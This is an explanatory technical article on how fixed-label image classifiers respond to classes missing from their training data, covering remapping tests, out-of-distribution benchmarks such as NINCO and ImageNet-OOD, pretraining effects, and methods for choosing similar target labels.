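# How image classifiers respond to classes they never saw, and what remapping those classes to similar known labels measures

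## What a fixed-label classifier does with a class it never saw

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its builders choose the list, collect example pictures for every label, and adjust the program until its labels match theirs on most of the examples. When the program is later given a picture of something not on the list, such as a new product in a shop's catalogue or an animal species missing from the examples, it still returns a label from the list. That label is wrong, but some wrong labels are more reasonable than others. For example, "automobile" is a better label for a truck than "frog" is. One way to judge a classifier on unfamiliar objects is therefore to choose the closest known label for each missing class in advance, a step called remapping, and then count how often the classifier returns it.

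### A truck without a label

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, is a convenient example. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew it from a much larger set of web images. It contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures.

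In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky defines "automobile" and "truck" so that they don't overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The classes are a little less distinct in the images. The keyword counts in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) show dump trucks, fire trucks, garbage trucks and a few bookmobiles in the truck class, while those in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) show some cabs and ambulances in the automobile class. An ambulance and a bookmobile probably look much alike at 32 pixels across.

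Suppose an experimenter removes every picture of a truck from the training set, the labelled pictures from which the classifier learns. The training set shrinks from 50,000 pictures to 45,000, and the label set, the list of possible answers, shrinks from ten to nine. The remaining classes, such as automobile and bird, are the known classes. Truck is an unseen class, and also a held-out class because the experimenter removed it on purpose. The experimenter then gives the trained classifier a picture of a fire truck.

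### From scores to a label

Most image classifiers of this kind are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose settings come from training. The last layer produces one number for each known label, the label's score or logit. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into values that look like probabilities: it raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. For label $i$ among $N$ known labels with scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$,

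$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier has only three labels, automobile, ship and airplane, and gives the fire truck scores of 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.87 for automobile, 0.12 for ship and 0.02 for airplane. (These add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The classifier returns the top label, which is the one with the largest value, here automobile. That value, 0.87, is the classifier's confidence.

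Confidence doesn't measure how the rest of the probability is spread, so researchers often report entropy as well, defined as $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally probable. The output for the fire truck has an entropy of 0.44, against a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three labels.

The formula's denominator includes only the known labels, so the values for those labels add up to one even when the picture belongs to none of them. The values also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −96, −98 and −100 give the same output as 4, 2 and 0. A picture that gets low scores for every label can therefore receive the same confidence as one that gets a high score for the right label, provided the gaps between scores are the same.

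Training does not correct this. The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which Dymond (2021) describes alongside softmax in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*. For a single labelled picture it reduces to $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. With the output above, the loss would be 0.14 if the picture were an automobile and 4.14 if it were an airplane. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the 45,000 pictures, all of which belong to one of the nine classes. The network's output for a truck is therefore a by-product of learning to classify those nine.

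There is also some reason to doubt that the outputs are true probabilities. Warden (2018), in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, points out that they rely on the assumption that each class appears as often in use as it did in training. For an animal classifier with a penguin label, that assumption fails in the Amazon jungle, where there are no penguins.

### Why "none of these" is missing

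Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give examples from networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose most used version has 1,000 classes. A picture of rocks was labeled "baseball", and a fish from outside the label set was labeled "hammerhead". The classifier returned these labels even though their softmax values were only 0.15 and 0.25, which is still far above the 0.001 that an even spread over 1,000 labels would give. Artificial pictures built to trigger a particular label got much higher values, 0.98 and 1.0, despite looking nothing like the object.

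An even spread of softmax values would not mean "none of these" either. A blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog may well produce 0.5 for each, and so may a sharp photograph of a fox. In Dymond's terms, the blurred photograph is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and the fox is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training set. A single list of softmax values does not distinguish the two.

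The obvious remedy is to add a label for everything else and train it on examples. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) did this for CIFAR-10, with a "dustbin" class of 30,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a related collection of 100 classes with 600 pictures each, grouped into 20 broader superclasses of five. To limit overlap with the ten known classes, it left out both vehicle superclasses and three groups of mammals. The dustbin therefore held no buses or motorcycles, which a network with an automobile label is likely to get wrong. But including classes so similar to the known ones could also cause errors. Warden expects that filling the extra class with a breed nearly identical to a known one would cause many pictures of the known breed to be labeled as the extra class. Bendale and Boult make the more basic objection that nobody can collect examples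 of every possible unknown object.

The other common remedy is to have the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, which works only to the extent that unfamiliar pictures produce low confidence. Without one of these additions, the classifier must give the fire truck one of its nine labels.

### The test in four steps

A remapping test turns that into a count.

1. Remove one or more classes from the training data.
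2. Train the classifier on what remains, in the ordinary way.
3. For each removed class, fix one similar known label as the right answer. For trucks this would be "automobile".
4. Show the classifier pictures from the removed classes and count the share that receive the fixed label. This share is the remapped accuracy.

The removal in the first step has to be complete, which is easy to get wrong if the classifier has several parts. One of the systems in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026), a paper on tracing malicious software to the hacking groups behind it, used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each group. Dropping the excluded group's classifier was not enough, because the remaining classifiers had trained on that group's samples as examples of "no". The experimenters had to retrain the whole set.

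The third step requires the most judgement. Sometimes an existing hierarchy suggests the label, such as the superclasses in CIFAR-100 or, for ImageNet classes, WordNet, a large hierarchy of word meanings. But classes grouped by meaning can look different. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, note that WordNet groups "umbrella" and "roof" together as coverings. Different rules for choosing the label can also disagree. Whichever rule the experimenter uses, they have to choose the label before anyone looks at the outputs, because otherwise they can always declare the most frequent answer the sensible one.

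All 6,000 truck images are available for the fourth step because none were used in training. If the classifier labeled 4,200 of them "automobile", the remapped accuracy would be 70%. If it spread its answers evenly over the nine labels, the accuracy would be about 11%.

### Noise, a default or a neighbour

Researchers run such a test because they suspect that image classifiers are brittle, meaning that they do well on pictures like those in the training set and fail abruptly on others. Shown trucks for the first time, a brittle model might give labels that vary from truck to truck without any relation to what the pictures show. It might instead give every unfamiliar object the same default label, such as "bird". A third possibility is that the model picks a similar known label, such as "automobile". Testing a single held-out class cannot always tell these apart. If the default label happened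 to be "automobile", a network could score 100% on trucks without using the picture at all. Holding out different classes in turn would reveal such a default.

Research on class unlearning, the attempt to erase one class from a network that has already learned it, provides some evidence on the reverse of the truck case. Researchers compare the unlearned network with one retrained from scratch without the class, which is what the first two steps above produce. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a ResNet18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it tended to label automobiles as trucks.

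They also fitted a rule that uses only the truck score to separate real trucks from images of the other known classes, then applied it to the automobiles. On average over three networks, the rule put 90.10% of the automobiles on the truck side. This figure is not a remapped accuracy, since an automobile can have a high truck score and a higher score for another class. The method also picks the nearest class after the fact, by taking the known class with the largest such figure. This hardly matters for automobiles, since trucks are the obvious guess, but it does matter for beavers in CIFAR-100, whose nearest class was shrew, at 74.87%, although CIFAR-100 groups beavers with otters and seals.

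Two further cases suggest that the response depends heavily on which labels remain, although both networks had been trained on the class before it was erased. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that after willow trees were removed from a CIFAR-100 network, 25% of the reassigned predictions went to palm tree, 17% to forest and 14% to oak. These answers are reasonable, but a test that accepted only "oak" would have marked most of them wrong. *NOVO* (2025) erased the superclass "people" from a network trained on the 20 superclasses, and the network then confused people with non-insect invertebrates, the group of crabs, snails and worms. No similar superclass remained, so it is hard to say which label would have been sensible.

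### Adversarial training and shortcuts

Brittleness has a narrower and better studied form. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can switch a classifier's label: in one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a hammerhead shark with nearly invisible alterations came out as a scuba diver. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to each training picture. Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, state the objective for a whole distribution of pictures. For a training set of $n$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it becomes

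$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \max_{d \in C(x_k)} \ell_w(x_k + d,\, y_k)$$

The inner part searches $C(x_k)$, the set of permitted changes to picture $x_k$, for the change $d$ that raises the loss $\ell$ the most. The outer part adjusts the network's settings $w$ to make this highest loss small on average over the training pictures. Every $y_k$ in the formula is still a known label, so adversarial training does not directly address trucks. Experiments are needed to determine whether it still changes the network's answer for them.

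A shortcut is a feature, such as texture or background, that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. If nearly all the automobiles in a training set are on asphalt, a network can do well by detecting asphalt. Shortcuts make a remapping test harder to interpret, since a network may label a truck "automobile" because of the road beneath it. The count in the fourth step is the same whether the wheels or the asphalt produced the match.

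### Relatives under other names

This procedure has no single founding paper and no settled name. Several lines of work use parts of it, differing mainly in which answers count as correct.

The measure closest to remapping is nearest category generalization, used in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2023), where "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. Instead of having a person choose a similar label, the measure takes the label of the nearest training picture as the right answer for each picture, so two pictures of trucks can have different right answers.

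*Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022) develops Raw Zero-Shot from the 2019 preprint. This method trains a classifier on all classes but one, then examines its whole softmax output for the missing class, without needing a single correct label. It repeats this for every class in turn. In the paper's hypothetical example, the classifier labels a giant panda 60% bear, for the body shape, and 39% zebra, for the stripes. Ordinary zero-shot learning is a different task because it supplies descriptions of the unseen classes, such as lists of colours and shapes, so that the program can name them.

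*Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026) applies the same hold-out design to network traffic, removing one online service at a time from the classifier. In one of its two settings, "forced classification", the classifier assigns every flow from the missing service to a known one. The paper does not specify in advance which known service is most similar to the missing one.

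Other related tests accept a broader category as the answer. *Arbor* (2026) holds out one class from every superclass with at least three classes, and the ideal answer for a picture from a held-out class is the superclass. The benchmarks of Santurkar and colleagues train the classifier on superclasses from the start. For example, it learns "dog" from poodles and terriers, then has to label Dalmatians. This is usually called subpopulation shift. It differs from the truck case because "dog" is the correct label for a Dalmatian, whereas "automobile" is only the closest available label for a truck.

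## When an image counts as unseen: new classes, new subclasses and new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a classifier trained on and the pictures it later receives. Researchers treat the Dalmatian, which has a correct label in "dog", and the truck, which has none, as different kinds of shift. Which kind applies depends on the photograph, the classifier's label set and everything in its training data.

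### Label-preserving and label-altering shift

Training pictures come from a joint distribution $P_{tr}(x, y)$, the probability of drawing image $x$ together with label $y$, and test pictures come from $P_{te}(x, y)$. Each of these is a product of two factors, $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$: how often such an image turns up, and which label is right for it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define label-preserving shift, or covariate shift, as a change in the first factor only:

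$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

An automobile in heavy rain may be rare in the training set and common in use, but the right label is "automobile" in both. In label-altering shift, or semantic shift, the labels themselves are new. With $\mathcal{Y}_{tr}$ for the labels in training and $\mathcal{Y}_{te}$ for those in the test,

$$\mathcal{Y}_{tr} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{te} = \emptyset, \qquad P_{tr}(y) = 0 \ \text{ for every } y \in \mathcal{Y}_{te}$$

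In the truck test, $\mathcal{Y}_{tr}$ contains the nine known labels and $\mathcal{Y}_{te}$ contains only "truck", which has probability zero in training.

A photograph of a Dalmatian in snow can be new to a classifier in three ways. If the classifier learned "dog" from other breeds, the Dalmatian is a new subclass, and the shift is label-preserving because the correct label is still available. If its labels are breeds and none of them is Dalmatian, the photograph belongs to an unseen class. If it has a Dalmatian label but every Dalmatian in its training data stood on grass, only the snow is new, and the shift is within a known class. Real label sets also differ in how finely they divide classes. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds while CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, so *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had to match the two sets of classes by hand.

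A classifier's labels may be narrower than the categories it has learned. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with only two labels, "dog" and "vehicle". Nothing in its training separates dogs from other animals, so it could equally well be an animal-versus-vehicle classifier, and a cat would then be a new kind of "animal" rather than a new class. Similarly, training on the labels automobile, ship, airplane and six animals doesn't require a network to distinguish automobiles from other road vehicles. Its "automobile" output may in effect mean "road vehicle", and a truck would then be a new kind of road vehicle rather than a new class. Remapping tests depend on this ambiguity, which Yang and colleagues tried to exclude from their dataset.

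### Near and far

Researchers often call an unseen class "near" if it is hard to tell from the known classes and "far" if it is easy. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the usual near case is pictures from CIFAR-100, and the usual far case is street photographs of house numbers. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) object that these terms are not well defined, because there is no measure of nearness that is independent of the model. They propose comparing unseen images with the training set in two separate ways, by appearance and by meaning.

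| | Same meaning as a known class | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | in-distribution (ordinary test picture) | Near |
| **Looks different** | Shifted | Far |

The scheme handles the Dalmatian well. For a classifier that learned "dog" from other breeds, the spotted coat looks unfamiliar but the meaning is familiar, so the picture is Shifted. For a breed classifier without a Dalmatian label, the picture is Near. Trucks are harder to place. They count as Near because they look like automobiles but have a different label. The scheme treats two things as having the same meaning only if they share a label, so a truck is no closer in meaning to "automobile" than a frog is. A charcoal sketch of a truck would be Far, although "automobile" is still the sensible answer for it. The scheme sorts pictures by whether a known label is correct, whereas a remapping test depends on which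 incorrect label is closest.

The way Mukhoti and colleagues measure meaning causes a second problem. They train several networks on the same classes and compute how much the networks disagree about a picture. With $p_t$ for the softmax output of network $t$ out of $T$, $\bar{p}$ for the average output and $H$ for entropy,

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, the average is an even split with entropy 0.69, each separate entropy is zero, and $I$ is 0.69. If both networks give 0.5 to each label, $I$ is zero. $I$ therefore distinguishes disagreement between networks from a picture that is ambiguous to every network. But $I$ is also zero if every network gives a truck 95% "automobile", so the measure places the truck among the known classes. It fails to flag as new the trucks that a remapping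 test would score as clear successes.

Mukhoti and colleagues made the study's Near pictures with an image generator they trained to keep the look of the training set while raising $I$. Many show patches of known objects in scrambled order. These pictures can test whether a detector flags novelty, but a remapping test could not use them because they have no similar known label.

The generated pictures were usually harder to detect as novel than real photographs. The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known-class picture gets a higher "known" score than a randomly chosen novel one, so guessing scores 50%. With softmax confidence as the score, a vision transformer (a common network design that processes an image as a grid of patches) reached 75.7% on the generated pictures and 90.8% on OpenImage-O, a set of real photographs. But a ResNet-50, an older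 design, was close to guessing on both kinds of picture, with 53.4% on the generated ones and 52.8% on the real ones in ImageNet-O.

In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2023) sort ImageNet's classes into three groups instead of two. Each class is in-distribution, near or far, depending on how closely its meaning relates to the labels of a classifier trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The classifier had labeled an ImageNet "alp" as "mountain" and a "mountain tent" as "campsite". Both images would usually count as belonging to unseen classes because they come from another dataset with different class names, but an alp is a mountain, so the first label is correct. Changing which classes counted as novel also changed which detection methods performed best.

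### Separating new classes from new styles

If the unseen classes come from a different source than the known ones, their pictures may also differ in lighting, framing or sharpness. A method can then appear to detect new classes when it is detecting a new photographic style. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate the effect of new classes from that of new styles. Its pictures come from ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 21,000 classes from which the usual 1,000 were selected, so the known and unseen classes went through the same collection process.

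They then removed every candidate class that might overlap with a known one:

- the 1,000 known classes, with all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet;
- everything under "organism", because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent ("herbivore" is not listed above "cattle");
- classes that fall under a known class once that class is widened as far as possible without absorbing another, which is the cat in the dog-and-vehicle example;
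- classes that people can't tell apart in pictures, such as viola and violin.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection and 6 hours of review, and left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The resulting set contains no animals or plants, so it cannot be used to test how classifiers respond to an unseen dog breed.

On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage of newer detection methods over plain softmax confidence mostly disappeared. Averaged over 13 networks, ASH-B was 5.5 points of AUROC ahead of softmax confidence on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which uses the network's internal features, was 4.3 points ahead on OpenImage-O and level on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over softmax confidence on ImageNet-OOD was 0.9 points.

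Yang and colleagues also compared the shifts directly by testing whether each method ranked sketches of known objects as more familiar than photographs of unknown ones. Every method did worse than chance. Softmax confidence scored 46.4% and ViM 31.8%, so the change in style caused more errors in the newer method. Even zooming in on an ostrich, a known class, lowered its ViM score from above those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures to above those of only 61.6%, although the classifier still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence.

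For remapping, this favours taking the unseen class from the same dataset as the known classes. Trucks removed from CIFAR-10 were collected in the same way as the automobiles that remain, so the experimenter has some assurance that class is the main difference. Trucks from another photograph collection would not give that assurance.

### Known objects in "unseen" pictures

Test pictures may show objects from known classes even when the class names don't overlap. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count a picture as out-of-distribution for ImageNet only if it contains no object from the 1,000 known classes, not even in the background. They inspected 400 random pictures from each of the test sets then in common use and counted those that did contain such an object, leaving out unclear cases.

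| Test set of supposedly unseen classes | Pictures containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy / hard | 53.4% / 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these overlaps are categorical, meaning that the "unseen" class is a known class under another name, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". Others are incidental, meaning that the picture happens to show a known class. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures are often of zebras.

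Filtering by name does not solve this. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) describes a careful filter that removes the known classes from ImageNet-21K, along with their broader and narrower terms, and leaves 12,563 classes with enough pictures. But WordNet does not list "police dog" as a broader or narrower term for any other dog class, so the filter would not remove it, even though most of its pictures show German shepherds, a known breed. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that someone has to check the pictures one by one. They checked every picture in their own set, NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes.

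The errors tend to count against better classifiers. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, had oranges in the background. A vision transformer correctly labeled the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect novelty. A ResNet-50 labeled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a success. A remapping test has a similar weakness. If its fixed label for flying foxes were a known mammal, it would count "orange" as a miss even though the picture contains oranges.

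The hardest classes in NINCO also show that detection can fail where remapping succeeds. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of known-class pictures. At that setting, their best detector still accepted as known 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which networks confused with bagels. Detection mostly failed on both classes, but a person would probably choose "sea lion" and "bagel" as their labels in a remapping test.

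Conversely, ordinary test pictures can contain objects from unseen classes, and these provide some natural examples of remapping. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish whose official label is "coral reef". ImageNet has no label for that fish, and the classifier labelled them "rock beauty", the most similar fish among its labels. Ordinary scoring counts this as an error. Peychev and colleagues call it a fine-grained out-of-vocabulary error and regard it as minor.

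A program finds such cases in two steps. It first retrieves the ten most similar training pictures and checks whether any belongs to the same group as the classifier's answer. It then collects candidate names from WordNet, both inside and outside ImageNet's label set, and a separate model, CLIP, chooses the best match. If that name is outside the label set, the error counts as out-of-vocabulary. Of one large vision transformer's 378 errors, the program put 49 in this category and a panel of experts put 54, but they agreed on only 20. The totals are therefore rough. They also don't measure how often unseen objects receive a sensible label, because an error enters the category only if the label was sensible.

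### Classes that come in through pretraining

So far "trained on" has meant the labelled pictures in the final dataset. But many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection, and the experimenter adds or adjusts only a small part. Removing trucks from CIFAR-10 doesn't remove them from that earlier collection. ImageNet has several kinds of truck, and a large scrape of the web probably has many more. If the pretraining collection included trucks, they are not an unseen class, even though the final classifier has no label for them.

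Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested how well pretrained networks detect classes that are new to the classifier but familiar from pretraining. They froze the networks and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10, then used pictures from ImageNet classes outside CIFAR-10's ten as the novel inputs. With a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels, softmax confidence detected these pictures with an AUROC of 95.8%. With MoCo v2, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, the AUROC was 69.4%, although the two networks were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10. With CLIP, pretrained on 400 million web images and their captions, it was 61.1%.

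The proposed explanation is that pretraining with labels packs each class into a tight cluster that tends to fall outside the regions of the known labels. When pretraining uses no class labels, pictures of the same class are more spread out, and some fall inside those regions. A detector based on distance to the nearest training pictures, rather than on softmax values, was almost perfect for all the ImageNet-pretrained networks. Image quality may explain some of that success, because enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are blurrier than ImageNet photographs.

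Other evidence suggests that overlap between the pretraining data and the novel classes matters less than the type of pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection, but not clearly more for the novel classes that ImageNet-21K contains. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) also reports that ImageNet-21K pretraining produced the strongest detectors, while CLIP pretraining in many cases gave at most a slight gain over using the 1,000 classes alone. *OpenPatch* (2023), which works with three-dimensional shapes instead of photographs, removed every related class from the pretraining data and repeated the test. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to having less data.

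The fur seals show that pretraining on a class does not guarantee that a detector will flag it as unseen. A classifier trained on all of ImageNet-21K labeled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals "fur seal", yet the detector that accepted 98% of them as known also used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. All these results concern detection, so they don't show whether pretraining on trucks makes a classifier more likely to answer "automobile". Any report of a remapping test on a pretrained network should at least state what the pretraining data contained.

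### When any text can be a label

CLIP and similar vision-language models weaken the idea of an unseen class further, because they have no fixed label list. CLIP is trained to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, the user supplies some labels as text, and the program returns the one whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) describes this procedure for OpenCLIP, an open version of the model. A user who wants a truck label can type "truck". If the user leaves it out, the model must choose among the remaining labels, as in a remapping test, but the omission doesn't mean that trucks were missing from its training.

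Recent work uses "unseen" in several senses for these models. In the weakest sense, a class is missing only from a later stage of training. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) trains an added component on 80% of each dataset's classes and holds out the other 20%. CLIP's own training data may include many images of the held-out classes, so this tests whether the component generalises.

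In the strictest sense, a class is unseen if it never appears in the pretraining data. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) claims that the match between images and text collapses for concepts missing from that data. Checking such a claim requires access to the data, which is available for open collections such as LAION-400M but not for most commercial models. Researchers can also use open collections to identify new combinations of familiar objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) assembles test images whose objects never occur together in a given pretraining set, then predicts performance from how often each object appears there.

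A third approach counts how often concepts appear in the training captions instead of sorting them into seen and unseen. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses generated pictures that each contain an ImageNet object and a second thing. CLIP labelled the ImageNet object more accurately when the two appeared together more often, relative to chance, in LAION-400M captions, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. The OpenCLIP study found a similar but looser pattern, with generally higher scores for groups of concepts that captions mention more often. These results suggest that a class can be unseen to different degrees, and that a familiar object can become harder to label because of what is next to it.

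Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *OODBench*, where they stop defining novelty by category. They argue that the concepts in web-scale data have no clear boundaries, and that nobody can verify a category's absence from data they can't inspect. They instead call an object novel if it probably got little attention in training, because it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, they use several CLIP-like models to score how well each object's name fits the picture, then have people check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and ten current models did noticeably worse on it even though the categories are common.

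Some of that drop probably comes from how the images were selected, since pictures that confuse several vision-language models are likely to confuse others. The changed definition also means that the benchmark no longer tests a class missing from training, as the truck example did. An oddly shaped chair at the edge of a photograph still has the correct label "chair", so it is a shift within a known class. Running the original test on CLIP would require removing every picture of a truck and every caption that mentions one from the 400 million training pairs, then retraining the model.

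## Choosing the similar known label and scoring the answers

A remapping test needs a target for each unseen class, which is the known label that counts as correct. For trucks, "automobile" seems the obvious choice, but for airplanes both "bird" and "ship" are plausible, and different ways of choosing give different answers. The scores can also mislead, because a classifier can score well while ignoring the image, or close to zero while separating trucks from deer almost perfectly.

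### Five ways to choose the target

The simplest method is for the experimenter to choose the similar label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this when they built ImageNet-Far, a set of rescaled ImageNet photographs for testing CIFAR-10 classifiers. CIFAR-10 has no label for ibexes, gazelles or zebras, so they counted ibexes and gazelles as "deer" and zebras as "horse". Networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 gave the chosen label 49.4% of the time, compared with 83.5% on CIFAR-10 itself. Some of the drop may come from the different source of the photographs. This was a remapping test, although the paper didn't call it one. The method takes little work, and readers can check each decision. But another experimenter might decide differently, and the score doesn't show which decisions were close.

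Another option is to take the known label that shares a superclass with the unseen class in a taxonomy, an existing hierarchy of categories. In the hierarchy that Santurkar and colleagues built for their benchmarks, limousines and trailer trucks both belong to "motor vehicle", which makes "automobile" the target for trucks. But the match depends on which level of the hierarchy is used. One level down, "car" and "truck" are separate superclasses, so trucks have no match. Deer share the superclass "ungulate" with horses, but one level up they share "mammal" with horses, cats and dogs, which leaves three candidates.

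In nearest category generalization, Yang and colleagues give every picture its own target, the label of the closest training picture. For an unseen picture $x$ and training pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the target is

$$m(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert x - x_i \rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. In pixel space, the list for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels. Two pictures are close if they have similar colours in the same places, so the nearest neighbour of a white truck under a pale sky may well be a ship.

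A picture can also move closer to the training set in pixel distance while becoming harder for people to recognise. The average CIFAR-10 test picture lies 9.21 from its nearest training picture, but the strongest reduction in contrast lowers this distance to 3.44.

Distance in feature space compares pictures by a network's internal values instead of by their pixels. Yang and colleagues take these values from the last layer of a separate small network trained without the unseen class, so the quality of the targets depends on that network. For known CIFAR-10 classes, the nearest neighbour in feature space has the correct label about 88% of the time, but on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes it does so only 14% of the time. The rule mislabels most known objects in that subset, so it is a poor guide to what an unseen object there resembles. The choice of space also has a large effect on the score.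 With trucks held out, ordinary networks matched the pixel-space target for 15% of trucks, while networks trained on the feature values matched the feature-space target for 84%.

A fourth option is to ask people. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 per picture, from 2,571 online participants. Each participant saw a picture surrounded by the ten labels, in shuffled positions, and clicked one. To remap trucks, the experimenter would have to collect new judgments without the "truck" label, because someone who clicks "automobile" for a truck when "truck" is available has probably misread a blurry picture rather than judged what a truck most resembles. The advantage of asking people is that their answers show how much they disagree about a target. If 55% choose "bird" for airplanes and 45% choose "ship", the experimenter knows not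 to put much weight on either.

The last option is to use the second-ranked label from another classifier. Kotyan and colleagues train a reference network on all the classes, show it pictures of the class that the tested network was not trained on, and discard the value for that class. Suppose the reference network gives a picture of a truck 0.90 for "truck", 0.08 for "automobile", 0.015 for "ship" and 0.005 for "airplane". Dividing the last three values by their sum, 0.10, gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The experimenter can use "automobile" as a single target label or use all three values as the target.

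This idea comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the full softmax output of a large one. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) gives an example for a picture of a dog: 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". These values rank the classes sensibly, but the last two are too small to affect training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) deals with this by dividing all the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A high temperature evens out the values without changing their order, so it changes a target that uses the whole list but not a single-label target.

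Peterson and colleagues object that a network isn't guaranteed to have learned the correct similarities. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect that it has, because the loss for a truck picture, $-\ln p_{\text{truck}}$, doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Sensible second choices have to come from features that the classes share, and those features may be shortcuts. If both networks associate trucks with automobiles because of the asphalt in the pictures, the test will count the shortcut as a success.

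### What is wrong with WordNet

ImageNet's creators built the dataset on WordNet, so WordNet is the obvious taxonomy for ImageNet classes. But Santurkar and colleagues list several ways in which a hierarchy of word meanings is a poor guide to how objects look.

- Some of its categories are abstract. Besides umbrellas and roofs, "coverings" includes window shades and pajamas. A superclass rule could make "umbrella" the target for a roof.
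- Depth is a poor measure of how specific a category is. The part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times the size of the part under "cat", so a distance that counts steps means different things for dogs and cats.
- A category can have more than one parent. In one automatic grouping of the ImageNet classes, "covering" and "commodity" had 49 classes in common. An unseen class can then share one superclass with one known label and another superclass with a second.

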